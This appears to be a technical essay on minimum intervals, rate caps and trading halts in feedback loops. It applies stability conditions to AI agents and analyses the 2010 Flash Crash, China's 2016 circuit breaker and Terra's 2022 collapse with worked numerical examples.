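The half-life rule applies when the rate of recovery is proportional to the deviation, but some systems recover at a fixed pace. Dashkovskiy and Mironchenko give a condition that also covers other kinds of recovery. For deviations of every size, the interval must be longer than the time it takes the system to recover from one action.

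A minimum interval between actions can work on ordinary days but fail after a big shock. For example, a queue might clear 10 surplus jobs an hour, while each action increases the surplus by 26.8 per cent. Clearing the jobs added by one action then takes 16 minutes when the surplus is 10 jobs and 2.7 hours when it is 100. With half an hour between actions, a surplus below about 19 jobs disappears and a larger one grows.

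Hespanha, Liberzon and Teel show that when recovery is proportional to the deviation and each action adds at most a fixed amount, the deviation stays bounded at any average interval between actions, however short. The rate cap then determines only how large the remaining deviation is. For example, if each action adds at most 5 units and the deviation has a half-life of one hour, it settles at no more than 10 units when the agents act hourly and 46 when they act every ten minutes.

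The gain must also stay the same when the agents wait longer. German petrol stations raised their prices in larger steps after they were limited to one increase a day. If a longer wait doubles the factor by which each action multiplies the deviation, the required interval grows by one half-life.

The theorem's least obvious assumption is that one measure V covers both the actions and the recovery. It is not enough for each to be stable alone. In an example with two queues, jobs in the second queue move to the first, and jobs in the first get finished, both at a continuous rate of 100 per cent an hour. If no new jobs arrived, about 37 per cent of the jobs in a queue would still be there after an hour. Whenever an agent acts, it clears both queues but creates four follow-up jobs in the second for every job it found in the first.

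Both queues empty if the agent does nothing. They also empty if it acts twice in immediate succession, because the first queue is still empty at the second action. If the agent acts once an hour, the follow-up jobs have time to reach the first queue, and the agent finds 47 per cent more jobs there each time. At one action every 15 minutes, the number falls by 22 per cent per action, and at one every three hours it falls by 40 per cent. Slowing this agent from four actions an hour to one would therefore destabilize a stable system, and only a much stricter cap would stabilize it again.

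The dwell-time condition is sufficient but, in general, not necessary. Because c and g describe the slowest recovery and the most harmful action, a system may well be stable at shorter intervals. For a single quantity with proportional recovery, the threshold is exact.

### Dwell times for software and AI agents

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang used an eight-second cooldown in their mobile network. It resembles a dwell time but depends on the measurement lag rather than on recovery. In their analysis, the lag makes an agent overshoot by at least two steps if it acts every five seconds, and by at least one if it waits eight. The share and the total capacity stay at the values the programs set, so a longer wait would not bring the loop gain below one.

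*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) applies the average dwell-time condition to an AI agent that adjusts a physical system's controllers or switches between them. Each switch can raise V by a certain factor, and V falls between switches. Adaptation and delay slow that fall, so the agent must wait longer between switches. With the constants from the paper's simulation, where the factor is 2.2 and the recovery rate is 0.609 per second, the agent must wait at least 1.30 seconds on average between switches. A delay of 0.1 seconds raises this minimum to 2.2 seconds, and with a delay of about 0.24 seconds, no interval is long enough.

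Eslami and Yu tested the prediction on a simulated system with two variables and two controllers, each of them stable alone. Fast switching between the controllers made the system unstable. They put the boundary at about 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 in another. If the condition is sufficient, the boundary can't be above 1.30 seconds, so their estimated constants may be slightly off. The prediction still agrees well with the simulations, but a fixed rule chose the controller in them, not a language model. Eslami and Yu concede that the necessary constants may be hard to determine for a language model.

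Eslami and Yu's analysis covers one agent. With several agents, the adaptation, the delays and the switching all count against the same recovery rate, but different agents may control them, so generally no single agent can check whether the total is within the limit. Eslami and Yu suggest a shared allowance or a supervisor, and the calculation for 100 separately capped agents leads to the same conclusion.

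An agent can also maintain a minimum interval between switches without a clock. Under a hysteresis rule, it reverses a decision only after its score for the alternatives has moved across a fixed band. Eslami and Yu show that the minimum interval is the width of the band divided by the score's maximum rate of change. The guarantee requires a known limit on that rate, which is hard to establish for a loop that might run away.

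Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes a similar rule for agents that run a company's computer systems. He describes a security agent that mistakes a rush of customers for an attack and blocks them. A capacity agent sees the traffic fall and shuts down servers. The security agent then releases the blocked customers onto too few machines. He would let an agent reverse a decision only if the reversal improves its objective by a set percentage. For eight possible modes of operation and a threshold of 10 per cent, he calculates an average wait of about 12 seconds.

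The 12 seconds is the wait that the threshold would produce. Goujon says there is no general formula for the wait that the system needs. The calculation applies to a particular kind of linear control system, and he acknowledges that nothing establishes that an AI agent meets those conditions. He calls applying it to agents a heuristic and reports no measurements. He also applies the waiting time to changes in the rules that govern the agents, but only to changes that give them more freedom. Restrictions take effect at once, so the cap does not slow the people who have to stop a runaway loop.

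## The five-second trading pause of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by five to six per cent in under five minutes and regained most of the loss within about 15 minutes. No news explained either move. The episode, known as the Flash Crash, centred on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only on an electronic exchange in Chicago. The E-mini stopped falling when the exchange paused trading in it for five seconds, and it began to rise as soon as trading resumed.

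A trading halt is a cooldown for a whole market. Unlike in an ordinary cooldown, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the five seconds. The exchange held these orders and executed them together when the halt ended.

### A cap that rose with the market's activity

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American futures and securities regulators. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, identify the company as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished.

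This rule limits the seller to a small share of the market but sets no fixed number of contracts per minute, so it only resembles a rate cap. If other traders trade more, the program sells more, even if they are only passing around contracts that nobody wants to keep. *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), published four days after the crash by CME Group, the exchange's owner, gives the volume for every five minutes. The last column shows how fast a seller taking exactly 9 per cent of that volume would have sold.

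| Period | Contracts traded | Sales per minute at 9 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 to 2:35 | 73,880 | 1,330 |
| 2:35 to 2:40 | 161,723 | 2,911 |
| 2:40 to 2:45 | 247,653 | 4,458 |
| 2:45 to 2:50 | 276,094 | 4,970 |
| 2:50 to 2:55 | 205,188 | 3,693 |

The permitted pace more than tripled in ten minutes while the price was falling. The sale took about 20 minutes; at the first rate in the table, it would have taken nearly an hour. The CFTC and SEC report that the same company took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of an earlier program, using methods that also took price and time into account. A fixed cap of 500 contracts a minute would have stretched the sale to two and a half hours, however busy the other traders were.

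### Contracts that nobody wanted to keep

Much of the extra volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold a position for long. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every regular E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These 16 together never held a net position above about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. The total never exceeded 6,000 even with the slower market makers, who also make their money by buying and reselling.

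The selling program was more than twelve times as large as the intermediaries' entire capacity. At its pace from 2:40 to 2:45, it could have filled that capacity in about 80 seconds if nobody else had bought. But traders who bought E-minis and sold the corresponding shares absorbed much of the selling, which spread the fall from futures to shares.

Once the high-frequency traders had reached their limits, they began to pass contracts among themselves. According to the CFTC and SEC, they traded over 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined position. An early draft of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) describes this as a "hot potato" effect. Kyle's *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (2014) points out that this volume sped up the sale because the program tied its pace to volume. At nine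 per cent of volume, those 27,000 contracts allowed the program to sell about 2,400, roughly twelve times as many as the high-frequency traders had taken off the market.

Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands h times in the following minute, counting the first sale. The program then sells 0.09 · h more contracts in the next minute as a result, so the gain of this part of the loop is 0.09 · h. The gain exceeds one only if h is above 11. Below that, sales level off at a higher rate. If each contract changes hands five times, the program sells 1.8 times as fast as it would if its own sales generated no volume, and if each changes hands ten times, it sells ten times as fast. Nobody knows the true value of h, because the records do not show which of the other trades the program caused. The link to volume may not have been enough on its own to make selling run away, but it could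 still have made the program sell much faster.

### The price loop and the shrinking order book

In the second part of the loop, a falling price led some traders to sell, and their sales pushed the price lower. Kirilenko and colleagues report that shortly before the halt, the high-frequency traders aggressively sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further as they did so. Some investors also had stop-loss orders, which trigger an immediate sale once the price falls to a preset level.

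The gain of this loop is the number of contracts that traders sell for each point the price falls, divided by the number of contracts it takes to push the price down a point. The second number depends on the order book, the list of buy and sell offers waiting at each price. By the time of the halt, the book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than one per cent of the number at the start of the day.

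The last trades before the halt show how much the gain depends on market depth. According to the preliminary report that the SEC (2010) published with the CFTC, several traders sold 1,100 contracts within half a second, and the price fell by 12.75 points, or about one point for every 86 contracts. At that depth, if a one-point fall induces traders to sell 100 more contracts, the gain is 1.16. If it had taken 1,000 contracts to move the price by a point, the same response would have given a gain of 0.1.

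A loop can therefore start to run away even if no agent changes its rule. Kirilenko and colleagues found evidence of this among high-frequency traders, whose positions tended to rise and fall with the price in the same second. This statistical relationship was the same during the crash as on the three days before, although the market makers' behaviour did change.

The exchange already had a rate cap and two step-size limits. CME Group lists automatic limits on messages per second, a maximum of 2,000 contracts per order and a rule that rejected any sell order priced more than 12 points below the last trade. None of these stopped the fall. By 2:45:28, a single order of the maximum size was nearly twice as large as all the remaining buy orders combined. The 12-point band moved down with each trade, so it did not limit the total fall.

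### The halt to the second

A safeguard called Stop Logic triggered the halt. Before the exchange's computer executed a chain of stop-loss orders, it checked whether they would move the E-mini by more than six points. If so, it paused trading instead. The sequence below combines details from the preliminary and final reports.

| Eastern time | E-mini price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2:40:00 | 1,113 | The steep part of the fall was about to begin |
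| 2:45:27 | 1,056 | The price fell 12.75 points in half a second |
| 2:45:28 | No trades | The gap between the best buy and sell offers reached 6.5 points, and the halt began |
| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 | Trading resumed, with 1,753 contracts changing hands at one price |
| 2:50:40 | Rising | The gap was back to its normal 0.25 points |
| About 2:51 | Rising | The selling program finished |
| 3:08 | Near its level before the drop | Most shares had also recovered |

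The halt could end after five seconds only if the orders in the book allowed the next trade to take place within six points of the last one. Otherwise, the exchange would have waited another five seconds and checked again. Unlike a minimum interval between actions, Stop Logic therefore did not require its designers to know in advance how long the market needed to recover.

Trading resumed with an auction, in which the exchange looks for a single price at which to execute the waiting orders. During the fall, each sale had lowered the price for the next seller and could set off further sales. In an auction, the exchange matches the waiting sell orders against all the waiting buy orders at once, so no trader can react to the first sale before the rest go through.

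### Whether buyers came back during the pause

In a statement of 1 October, CME Group (2010) says that the pause allowed traders to supply much-needed liquidity, meaning orders for others to trade against, and that this led to the recovery. The exchange was defending its own safeguard, but some of the evidence supports its explanation.

Just before the pause, half a second of selling pushed the price down 12.75 points on 1,100 contracts. When trading resumed five seconds later, more contracts than that changed hands at a slightly higher price, so there must have been willing buyers. According to the SEC's preliminary report, buy and sell orders were also roughly in balance after the pause. Aldrich and colleagues reconstructed the order book from data stamped to the millisecond and found that the excess of sell orders fell back to its earlier level after the halt, then turned into an excess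 of buy orders.

The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the remaining 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, so it sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall. The price rose anyway, so the recovery cannot have come from an end to the program's sales. The pause hardly slowed the program either, because five seconds without trades reduce a minute's volume by only about a twelfth, or some 400 contracts at the pace of that moment.

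But most of the buyers who returned were not the usual intermediaries. Several of the most active traders stopped trading within seconds of the halt and stayed away for some time. The six accounts that the preliminary report classes as liquidity providers took part in 50 per cent of the trading at 2:30, 46 per cent by the halt and 41 per cent by 3:00. The market also remained fragile. After trading resumed, the gap between the best buy and sell offers reached about 11 times its normal width and took five minutes to close.

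If the gap closed at a steady proportional rate in those five minutes, it halved about every 90 seconds, and a five-second wait would have closed only 4 per cent of it. The gradual recovery described by the half-life rule therefore can't explain why such a short halt worked, if it did. A faster mechanism could explain it, and the auction is the obvious candidate because it interrupted the chain of sales and gathered all the buyers at one price.

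### What else could have ended the fall

Nobody can know how the E-mini would have traded that afternoon without the halt. Prices may also rebound after any Stop Logic event even if the halt does nothing, because the exchange halts trading only after a sudden, extreme move, which may well have gone too far. At 1,056 points, the E-mini was 5 per cent cheaper than five minutes earlier, with no bad news in between, and that alone could have attracted buyers who needed a few seconds to notice.

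The high-frequency traders may also have been close to running out of contracts to sell. Their holdings had peaked at a few thousand contracts, and they had already sold about 2,000 of them. Selling only what they had bought would have limited how much they could add to the fall.

Aldrich and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on delays in the data that traders received. During the crash, the public record of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, fell further and further behind, so old prices arrived as if they were new. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to be labeled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Computers that had stopped trading because their data made no sense could then have started again. The labeling began shortly after the halt, so the timing fits both explanations. Aldrich and colleagues call their observations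 preliminary and do not rule out that the halt allowed the data to be corrected.

Aldrich and colleagues also show that the halt did not repair the link between markets. Orders for SPY in New Jersey normally respond to E-mini trades in Chicago within 7 or 8 milliseconds. This response was intact up to the halt, disappeared for the eight minutes after it, and returned only at about 2:55. For roughly three minutes, SPY traded at a premium to the E-mini that reached five index points or more. Traders would usually eliminate such a difference at once, but Aldrich and colleagues suspect that the firms that would have done so had reached their risk limits. The halt may have separated the markets, although the price link had already broken about a minute before it.

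The cause of the fall is disputed too. The American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to it by placing large sell orders he never meant to execute. Aldrich and colleagues estimate that 2,400 extra contracts at the price levels he used lower the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a per cent). The E-mini lost about 500 basis points in the minutes before the halt. They consider the large sale, in an already nervous market, a sufficient explanation and support this with a simulation, but they concede that other explanations could also fit.

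Earlier halts would allow a better test. Stop Logic paused trading in CME Group's share-index futures 29 times between 2007 and May 2010, including 14 times in the E-mini. A researcher could compare what happened after these halts with what happened after equally sudden moves that just missed the threshold. If prices recovered equally often without a halt, the pause probably contributed little to the recovery.

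### A halt in only one place

Halting the futures did not stop the fall in individual shares. Procter & Gamble, which had traded above $60, fell to $39.37 at 2:47:15, almost two minutes after the E-mini had started to recover. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40.

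The New York Stock Exchange had its own brake for some of these shares. When a share's price moved too far, the exchange switched from automatic trading to a slower auction run by people, as it did for Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52. Other exchanges kept trading the same share as before. CME Group argues that orders moved to these exchanges, where there may have been fewer buyers, and pushed the price down further.

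If that is right, slowing one exchange raised the gain on the others, because the same sales met a thinner order book and each moved the price more. The SEC's preliminary report leaves the question open, noting that some people blamed the slow auctions for making the falls worse, while others thought they had attracted additional buyers. CME Group also had an interest in blaming the share exchanges.

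In June 2010, the SEC approved a rule that closes this gap. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that all American exchanges must stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moves by 10 per cent within five minutes. Under this rule, Procter & Gamble would have stopped trading everywhere at about $55. An advisory committee to the two regulators later judged that the five-second pause in the futures had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The committee also warned that five seconds could be too short if important news caused the fall. In that case, the news would justify a lower price, and a pause could only give traders time to agree on it.

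### Making orders stay longer

A minimum resting time requires every order to remain in the book for a set period, for example half a second, before the trader can cancel it. This is a rate cap on cancellations, meant to stop buyers from withdrawing their orders as soon as the price begins to fall. A fee for each cancelled order has a similar aim but lets traders cancel immediately if they are willing to pay.

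An agent-based model, in which a computer simulates many traders who follow simple rules, can show what happens when cancellations become rarer. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) simulates a market for one asset with an order book. The slow traders act by the clock, on average once every 20 periods. The 100 high-frequency traders act when the price moves enough, so they act more often when it swings more. Neither group receives news of a crash, but sudden crashes still occur because the high-frequency traders open wide gaps between buy and sell offers and tend to sell at the same time.

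In repeated runs with different cancellation rates, crashes were more frequent but shorter when the high-frequency traders cancelled orders more often. A minimum resting time or a cancellation fee would therefore probably make crashes rarer but recoveries slower. Recoveries may be slower because sell orders placed during the fall would also remain in the book, and buyers would have to fill them before the price could rise.

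Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much damage the crashes do. Ten one-minute crashes may do less damage than two one-hour crashes, since investors who don't trade during a one-minute crash lose nothing. The simulated traders also can't adapt to such a rule. Real traders would know they could no longer withdraw an offer quickly, so they might offer fewer contracts or worse prices from the start. The order book would then be thinner before a crash begins, which would raise the gain.

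### China's circuit breaker of January 2016

The five-second pause in Chicago came without warning and did very little harm to traders caught in it. China tried a much longer halt with a publicly known threshold. From 4 January 2016, its exchanges stopped all share trading for fifteen minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, moved 5 per cent from the previous day's close. If the move reached 7 per cent, the exchanges closed for the rest of the day.

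The index fell through both thresholds on the first day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed about half an hour after opening. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the circuit breaker from 8 January. It conceded that the rule had shown a magnet effect, in which traders sell sooner because they fear a halt will stop them from selling, and so trigger the halt.

Such a rule can turn a stable loop into an amplifying one. Suppose that bad news lowers an index by 1.9 per cent, and that each fall causes sales that lower it by another 0.6 times as much. The gain is 0.6, so the falls would total 4.75 per cent and no halt would be necessary.

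Suppose that once the index has fallen more than 4 per cent, traders become anxious about a halt at 5 per cent, and their anxiety raises the gain to 1.1.

| Round | Total fall without a threshold | Total fall with a halt at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| 2 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| 3 | 4.13 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 4.38 | 4.59 |
| 5 | 4.53 | 5.08 |

The halt begins in the fifth round. Without the halt rule, the index would have stayed above the threshold that day, so the rule added gain just where its designers wanted to remove it.

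The speed of the falls in January 2016 supports this explanation. After the fifteen-minute halt on 4 January, the index's loss grew from 5 to 7 per cent in less than ten minutes. On 7 January, the same drop took about two minutes. By then, traders had seen that a first halt could lead to a second, that the two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and that anyone who failed to sell in time would have to wait until the next day.

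However, the market had other reasons to fall. Investors were worried about weak manufacturing figures and a falling currency, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. A fast fall will reach any threshold quickly, whether or not traders are thinking about the threshold. Chinese shares also lost more than 6 per cent on 26 January, when there was no circuit breaker, although that fall was spread over a full day of trading. With only two days of halts to study, nobody can separate the effect of the rule from that of the news with much confidence.

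The incentive to sell early grows with the length of the halt and with how easily traders can predict it. Both were much greater in China than in Chicago, where a trader who failed to sell before the halt could do so five seconds later. A longer halt gives buyers more time to return, but it also gives sellers a stronger reason to sell before it begins. A designer who lengthens a halt because it was too short for recovery may therefore have to move the threshold farther from the levels the market reaches on an ordinary bad day.

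## Terra's limit on daily minting in May 2022

Terra, a cryptocurrency network that collapsed in May 2022, had two main tokens. TerraUSD, or UST, was a stablecoin, a token that is supposed to be worth exactly one dollar. Luna had a floating price. Users could exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna at any time, and the software would destroy the UST. This was Terra's riskiest transaction, and the software charged more for it the faster users made it. That was a softer limit than China's circuit breaker, which stopped trading at a fixed threshold.

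This exchange gave traders a reason to defend UST's one-dollar price. If UST fell to 90 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for a dollar's worth of Luna and sell the Luna for a ten-cent profit before fees. Each swap took a UST out of circulation, which supported its price. It also added Luna, which lowered Luna's price, according to Terra's guide to the protocol. The next swap then had to create more Luna to make up a dollar's worth.

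The software exchanged UST only for Luna, so a fall in Luna's price gave UST holders another reason to leave, which closed the loop. Liu, Makarov and Schoar (2023), in *Anatomy of a Run*, traced the collapse through blockchain records and found that it began when a few large holders of UST moved their money on 7 May and others followed. In principle, the loop need not start if investors treat every UST as a claim on Luna, because Luna's price then already allows for the new tokens and a swap does not lower it. Liu, Makarov and Schoar conclude from online discussions that many investors didn't think this way.

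### A limit without a maximum

The limit consisted of two virtual pools, which were numbers in the software rather than stores of real tokens. According to *Market*, Terra's technical description of this mechanism, both pools start at the same size. A swap adds UST to one and takes Luna from the other so that the product of their values stays constant. If each pool starts at 1,000, the first 100 UST returns Luna worth 90.91, a shortfall (or "spread") of 9.09, and the next 100 returns Luna worth 75.76, a spread of 24.24. The network adds a block of transactions every few seconds, and after each block the software moves the pools part of the way back to their starting size.

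In May 2022, each pool had a base size of 50 million SDR (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, then worth about $1.34) and a recovery period of 36 blocks. CoinDesk's *Terra Founder Do Kwon Supports Community's UST Proposal, LUNA Slides* (2022) reports that Do Kwon, co-founder of Terraform Labs, the company behind Terra, put the resulting capacity at $293 million a day. Liu, Makarov and Schoar give the same figure and date it to a vote in February 2022.

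The $293 million a day is best understood as the amount that could pass at a spread of about 2 per cent, and the parameters roughly confirm this. Suppose a block takes six seconds and closes one thirty-sixth of the remaining gap. At a steady 14,100 SDR per block, or about $280 million a day at February's exchange rate, the gap settles at about half a million SDR and the spread at 2 per cent. More could pass at a wider spread, and Terra advertised that "swaps of any size can be serviced".

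The next table gives the estimated spread for a steady flow of swaps, with $293 million a day at 2 per cent as the starting point. The last column uses the looser settings that Kwon supported during the crisis.

| UST swapped per day | Spread in May 2022 | Spread under the looser settings |
|---|---|---|
| 293 million | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1.2 billion | 8% | 2% |
| 3 billion | 18% | 5% |
| 8 billion | 39% | 13% |

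Also, with these settings, half of any gap in the pools closes in about two and a half minutes if nobody swaps. A pause in swapping therefore reset the limit, but Luna's price did not recover in that time.

Terra's developers designed the spread to protect against price manipulation, not against a run. The software took Luna's price from outside exchanges, so a trader could have pushed that price down, swapped a large amount of UST at the false price and reversed the trade. To guard against this, the spread kept the swap less liquid than the exchanges. As the exchanges grew, votes raised the swap's capacity from $400,000 a day to $20 million in February 2021, then to $135 million and later to $293 million.

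The limit had not prevented a much larger conversion in November 2021, when the capacity was $135 million a day. Terra's community fund converted about 89 million Luna into UST within a few days, at a fee of 30 per cent, and raised the supply of UST from 2.5 to 6.5 billion.

### Dollars and tokens

Even a hard limit of $293 million a day would not have capped the number of Luna created, because each swap paid out a dollar value of Luna rather than a fixed number of tokens.

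| Price of one Luna | Luna created by $293 million of swaps |
|---|---|
| $119.18 (the peak, on 5 April 2022) | 2.5 million |
| $1 | 293 million |
| $0.09 | 3.3 billion |
| $0.01 | 29.3 billion |
| $0.00001 | 29.3 trillion |

The number of Luna that can be minted in a day under the cap is inversely proportional to Luna's price. It is 293 million at a price of one dollar and 29.3 billion at one cent.

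A short calculation shows what does determine the supply. Let S be the number of Luna and M their total market value, so that one Luna costs M/S. Swapping a small amount of UST worth dR dollars then creates S · dR/M new Luna. If M stays the same while holders redeem R dollars in total, the supply grows to

S · e^(R/M).

This formula does not depend on how long the redemptions take. Terra had about 18.5 billion UST outstanding when the run began, and Luna's market value, M, was about $22 billion. Redeeming every UST would have multiplied the Luna supply by 2.3 if that value had held. The supply would multiply by 40 at a market value of $5 billion, and by about 108 million at $1 billion. A rate cap spreads the total redeemed, R, over more days, whereas a total budget would have limited R itself. Neither keeps M from falling when Luna holders sell because they expect the redemptions.

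### From 7 to 13 May

The table combines figures from Liu, Makarov and Schoar, from CoinDesk, and from The Block's *Terra outlines stablecoin support measures as Luna slides below 10 cents* (2022).

| Date | UST | Luna | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | About $0.98 at its lowest | Market value about $4 billion above the UST supply | Two large holders withdraw nearly 400 million UST from Anchor, a savings program on Terra that paid 19.5 per cent |
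| 9 May | $0.75 or less | Market value falls to the level of the UST supply | Withdrawals accelerate in the evening |
| 11 May | Below $0.35, then a partial recovery | $2.20 | Kwon supports proposal 1164 to loosen the limit |
| 12 May | About $0.59 | $0.09 | The proposal passes its threshold with six days of voting left |
| 13 May | Below $0.20 | About $0.000001 | Validators, who run the network's computers, disable the swap |

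Between 11 and 13 May, the supply of Luna rose from less than 1 billion to 5.89 trillion. At a price of $0.00001 per Luna, $59 million of swaps, a fifth of one day's nominal capacity, is enough to create that many.

Prices reported for these days conflict. Liu, Makarov and Schoar describe Luna falling from $50 on 11 May, but CoinDesk reported a price of $2.20 that day, so the $50 probably belongs to an earlier day. CoinDesk's *Terra Blockchain Resumes Following 9-Hour Halt* (2022) gave a price of about $0.008 on 13 May. At that price, 5.89 trillion tokens would have been worth $47 billion, more than twice Luna's total value before the run, so the price must have been out of date.

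### Whether the limit delayed the collapse or blocked the rescue

At the nominal capacity of $293 million a day, redeeming all 18.5 billion UST would have taken 63 days. But Liu, Makarov and Schoar count 7.42 billion UST swapped between 7 and 13 May, an average of 1.06 billion a day, or 3.6 times that capacity.

The spread deterred many holders from swapping UST for Luna. Of the 12 billion UST in Anchor, at most 700 million was swapped, and most of the rest went to exchanges. Liu, Makarov and Schoar attribute this to the fees and to uncertainty about the price holders would get for the new Luna. The limit therefore slowed the creation of Luna partly by leading holders to sell their UST on exchanges, where no limit applied.

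The opposite view, based on that diversion, is that the limit stopped the arbitrage that should have restored the peg. On 11 May, Kwon gave the spread as 40 per cent. With UST at 60 cents, a trader who bought one UST and swapped it at that spread would get Luna worth 60 cents and earn nothing. According to Cryptonewz (2022), the proposal's text attributed the slow removal of UST to the limit, describing the removal as "hindered by the BasePool size". The same complaint had appeared in several articles in May 2021, when UST fell about 10 per cent below its peg.

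In both episodes, Liu, Makarov and Schoar found that the spread closely tracked the discount on UST. This fits the complaint, since the spread left traders little to gain. But it doesn't show that the spread caused the discount, because a larger discount also attracts more swaps, and more swaps raise the spread. A spread of 40 per cent can't have lasted long. By the estimate above, it corresponds to more than 8 billion UST a day, which is more than holders swapped in the whole week.

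Both views describe a real effect, but on different tokens. Swapping UST for new Luna raises the price of UST and lowers the price of Luna, so a limit on swaps slows both the correction in UST and the amplification of Luna's fall. The amplification depends on whether the recipients sell the new Luna. In May 2021, Terraform Labs made nearly all the swaps itself and presumably kept the Luna, and an outside trading firm allegedly bought UST to support its price. UST returned to its peg, even though Luna had fallen from $16 to $4.

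From the evening of 9 May 2022, all UST holders could have redeemed at a dollar only if new buyers had paid as much for Luna as all existing Luna was worth. Cheaper swaps would have helped the holders who got out first, but could not have supplied the money needed to redeem everyone's UST. The case against the limit is therefore stronger for a small disturbance than for the run that destroyed Terra.

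### Raising the limit during the run

Proposal 1164 would have doubled the base pool to 100 million SDR and halved the recovery period to 18 blocks. Each change doubles the flow at a given spread, so together they quadruple it, from $293 million to $1,172 million a day. Kwon rounded the higher figure to $1.2 billion. He argued that UST could not recover until the system had absorbed the UST of everyone who wanted to leave. According to the proposal, this would lower Luna's price at first, but a restored peg would eventually stabilize it.

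At four times the pace, full redemption would have taken about 16 days instead of 63, and the final number of Luna would have been the same for any given market value.

But the announcement could lower that market value before the limit changed. CoinDesk reports that Luna fell to $2.20 within an hour as traders anticipated a larger supply. Luna was already collapsing, so nobody knows how much of that fall the proposal caused, but anyone who expected four times as much new Luna each day had a reason to sell immediately.

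The looser limit would have come too late, because on 12 May the vote still had six days to run and the validators disabled the swap the next day. The network needed about a week to loosen the limit but only hours to stop the swaps. Goujon's rule for software agents has a similar asymmetry, which protects less when the agents can read the announcement and act before the limit starts to loosen.

Terraform Labs also planned to destroy 1.39 billion UST from the community fund and an incentive program without creating any Luna in return. Destroying UST this way doesn't feed the loop, but it helps only to the extent that somebody would otherwise have sold or redeemed those tokens.

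### A limit on tokens or an earlier halt

Terra tried neither a limit on the number of new Luna nor an early halt, so their effects are a matter of inference.

If the software had limited growth in the Luna supply to 1 per cent a day, the supply would have grown by 7 per cent in a week instead of more than 5,000-fold. But growth of 1 per cent a day can still compound to a 38-fold increase in a year. A fixed limit of 10 million Luna a day would add at most 3.65 billion over the same period.

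UST holders would have borne the losses. A cap of 10 million tokens a day would have covered $22 million of redemptions with Luna at $2.20, but only $900,000 at nine cents. Nearly all other holders would have had to sell their UST on an exchange at the market price, so the peg would probably have broken sooner. A limit on dollars keeps redemption open while diluting Luna holders, whereas a limit on tokens protects them by cutting off redemption for UST holders.

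Limiting the number of tokens would also have protected control of the network, because each Luna carried a vote. By 13 May, the tokens that existed before the final surge made up less than 0.02 per cent of the supply. According to Forkast, the validators first stopped the network on 12 May to prevent a hostile takeover through cheap votes, not to stop the creation of Luna.

A halt early on 11 May would have kept the supply of Luna below 1 billion, but it could not have replaced the missing money, and trading would have continued on outside exchanges. In Chicago, by contrast, there were buyers, and the five-second pause gave them time to return.

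The prospect of a halt could also have started the run earlier. In a model by Uhlig, an economist at the University of Chicago, people sell UST once the probability that the swap will close exceeds their own threshold. His data suggest that most holders waited until that probability was fairly high. An unannounced halt would therefore have trapped most of them, but announcing it in advance would have given them a reason to sell sooner, as in China.

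Outside reserves address the shortage of money directly. Calandra (2024) proposes two such reserves, a pool of another stablecoin to restore the price automatically and a pool of bitcoin to prevent hyperinflation of the Luna-type token. Terra also had a reserve, mostly in bitcoin. During the run, its managers spent about $2.5 billion from it on UST and Luna, enough to buy about one-seventh of the outstanding UST at a dollar each.

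## Agents that choose routes from out-of-date reports

A limit like Terra's slows a loop that is already running away, but a cap can also destabilize a stable loop, as happened when one slowed the only agent correcting ten others. Slower updating can also destabilize a loop when agents keep acting on one report until the next arrives, because they continue correcting a deviation for longer after it is gone.

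Suppose an operator reads the level of a water tank every T hours and sets a pump to remove water at k times the surplus per hour, or to add it if there is a shortage. The pump keeps that setting until the next reading. Over the interval it changes a deviation x by −kT · x, so the operator next finds a deviation of

(1 − kT) · x.

The deviation shrinks only if kT is below 2. With k = 1 per hour and a surplus of 10 centimetres, the pump removes 10 centimetres an hour. The level is right if the operator returns after one hour, but 15 centimetres too low if the operator returns after 2.5 hours.

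| Time between readings | Factor per reading | Deviation at the next three readings (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.5 | +5, +2.5, +1.25 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 hours | −0.5 | −5, +2.5, −1.25 |
| 2 hours | −1 | −10, +10, −10 |
| 2.5 hours | −1.5 | −15, +22.5, −33.75 |

The factor has the same form as in partial adjustment, where kT is the fraction of the way to the target, but here a long wait can push that fraction above one. The gain depends on T, unlike in the growth formula, so a cap of one reading every 2.5 hours causes a loop that could settle within an hour to overshoot. To make the slower pace safe, the operator has to reduce the correction strength k to less than 2/T, or 0.8 per hour.

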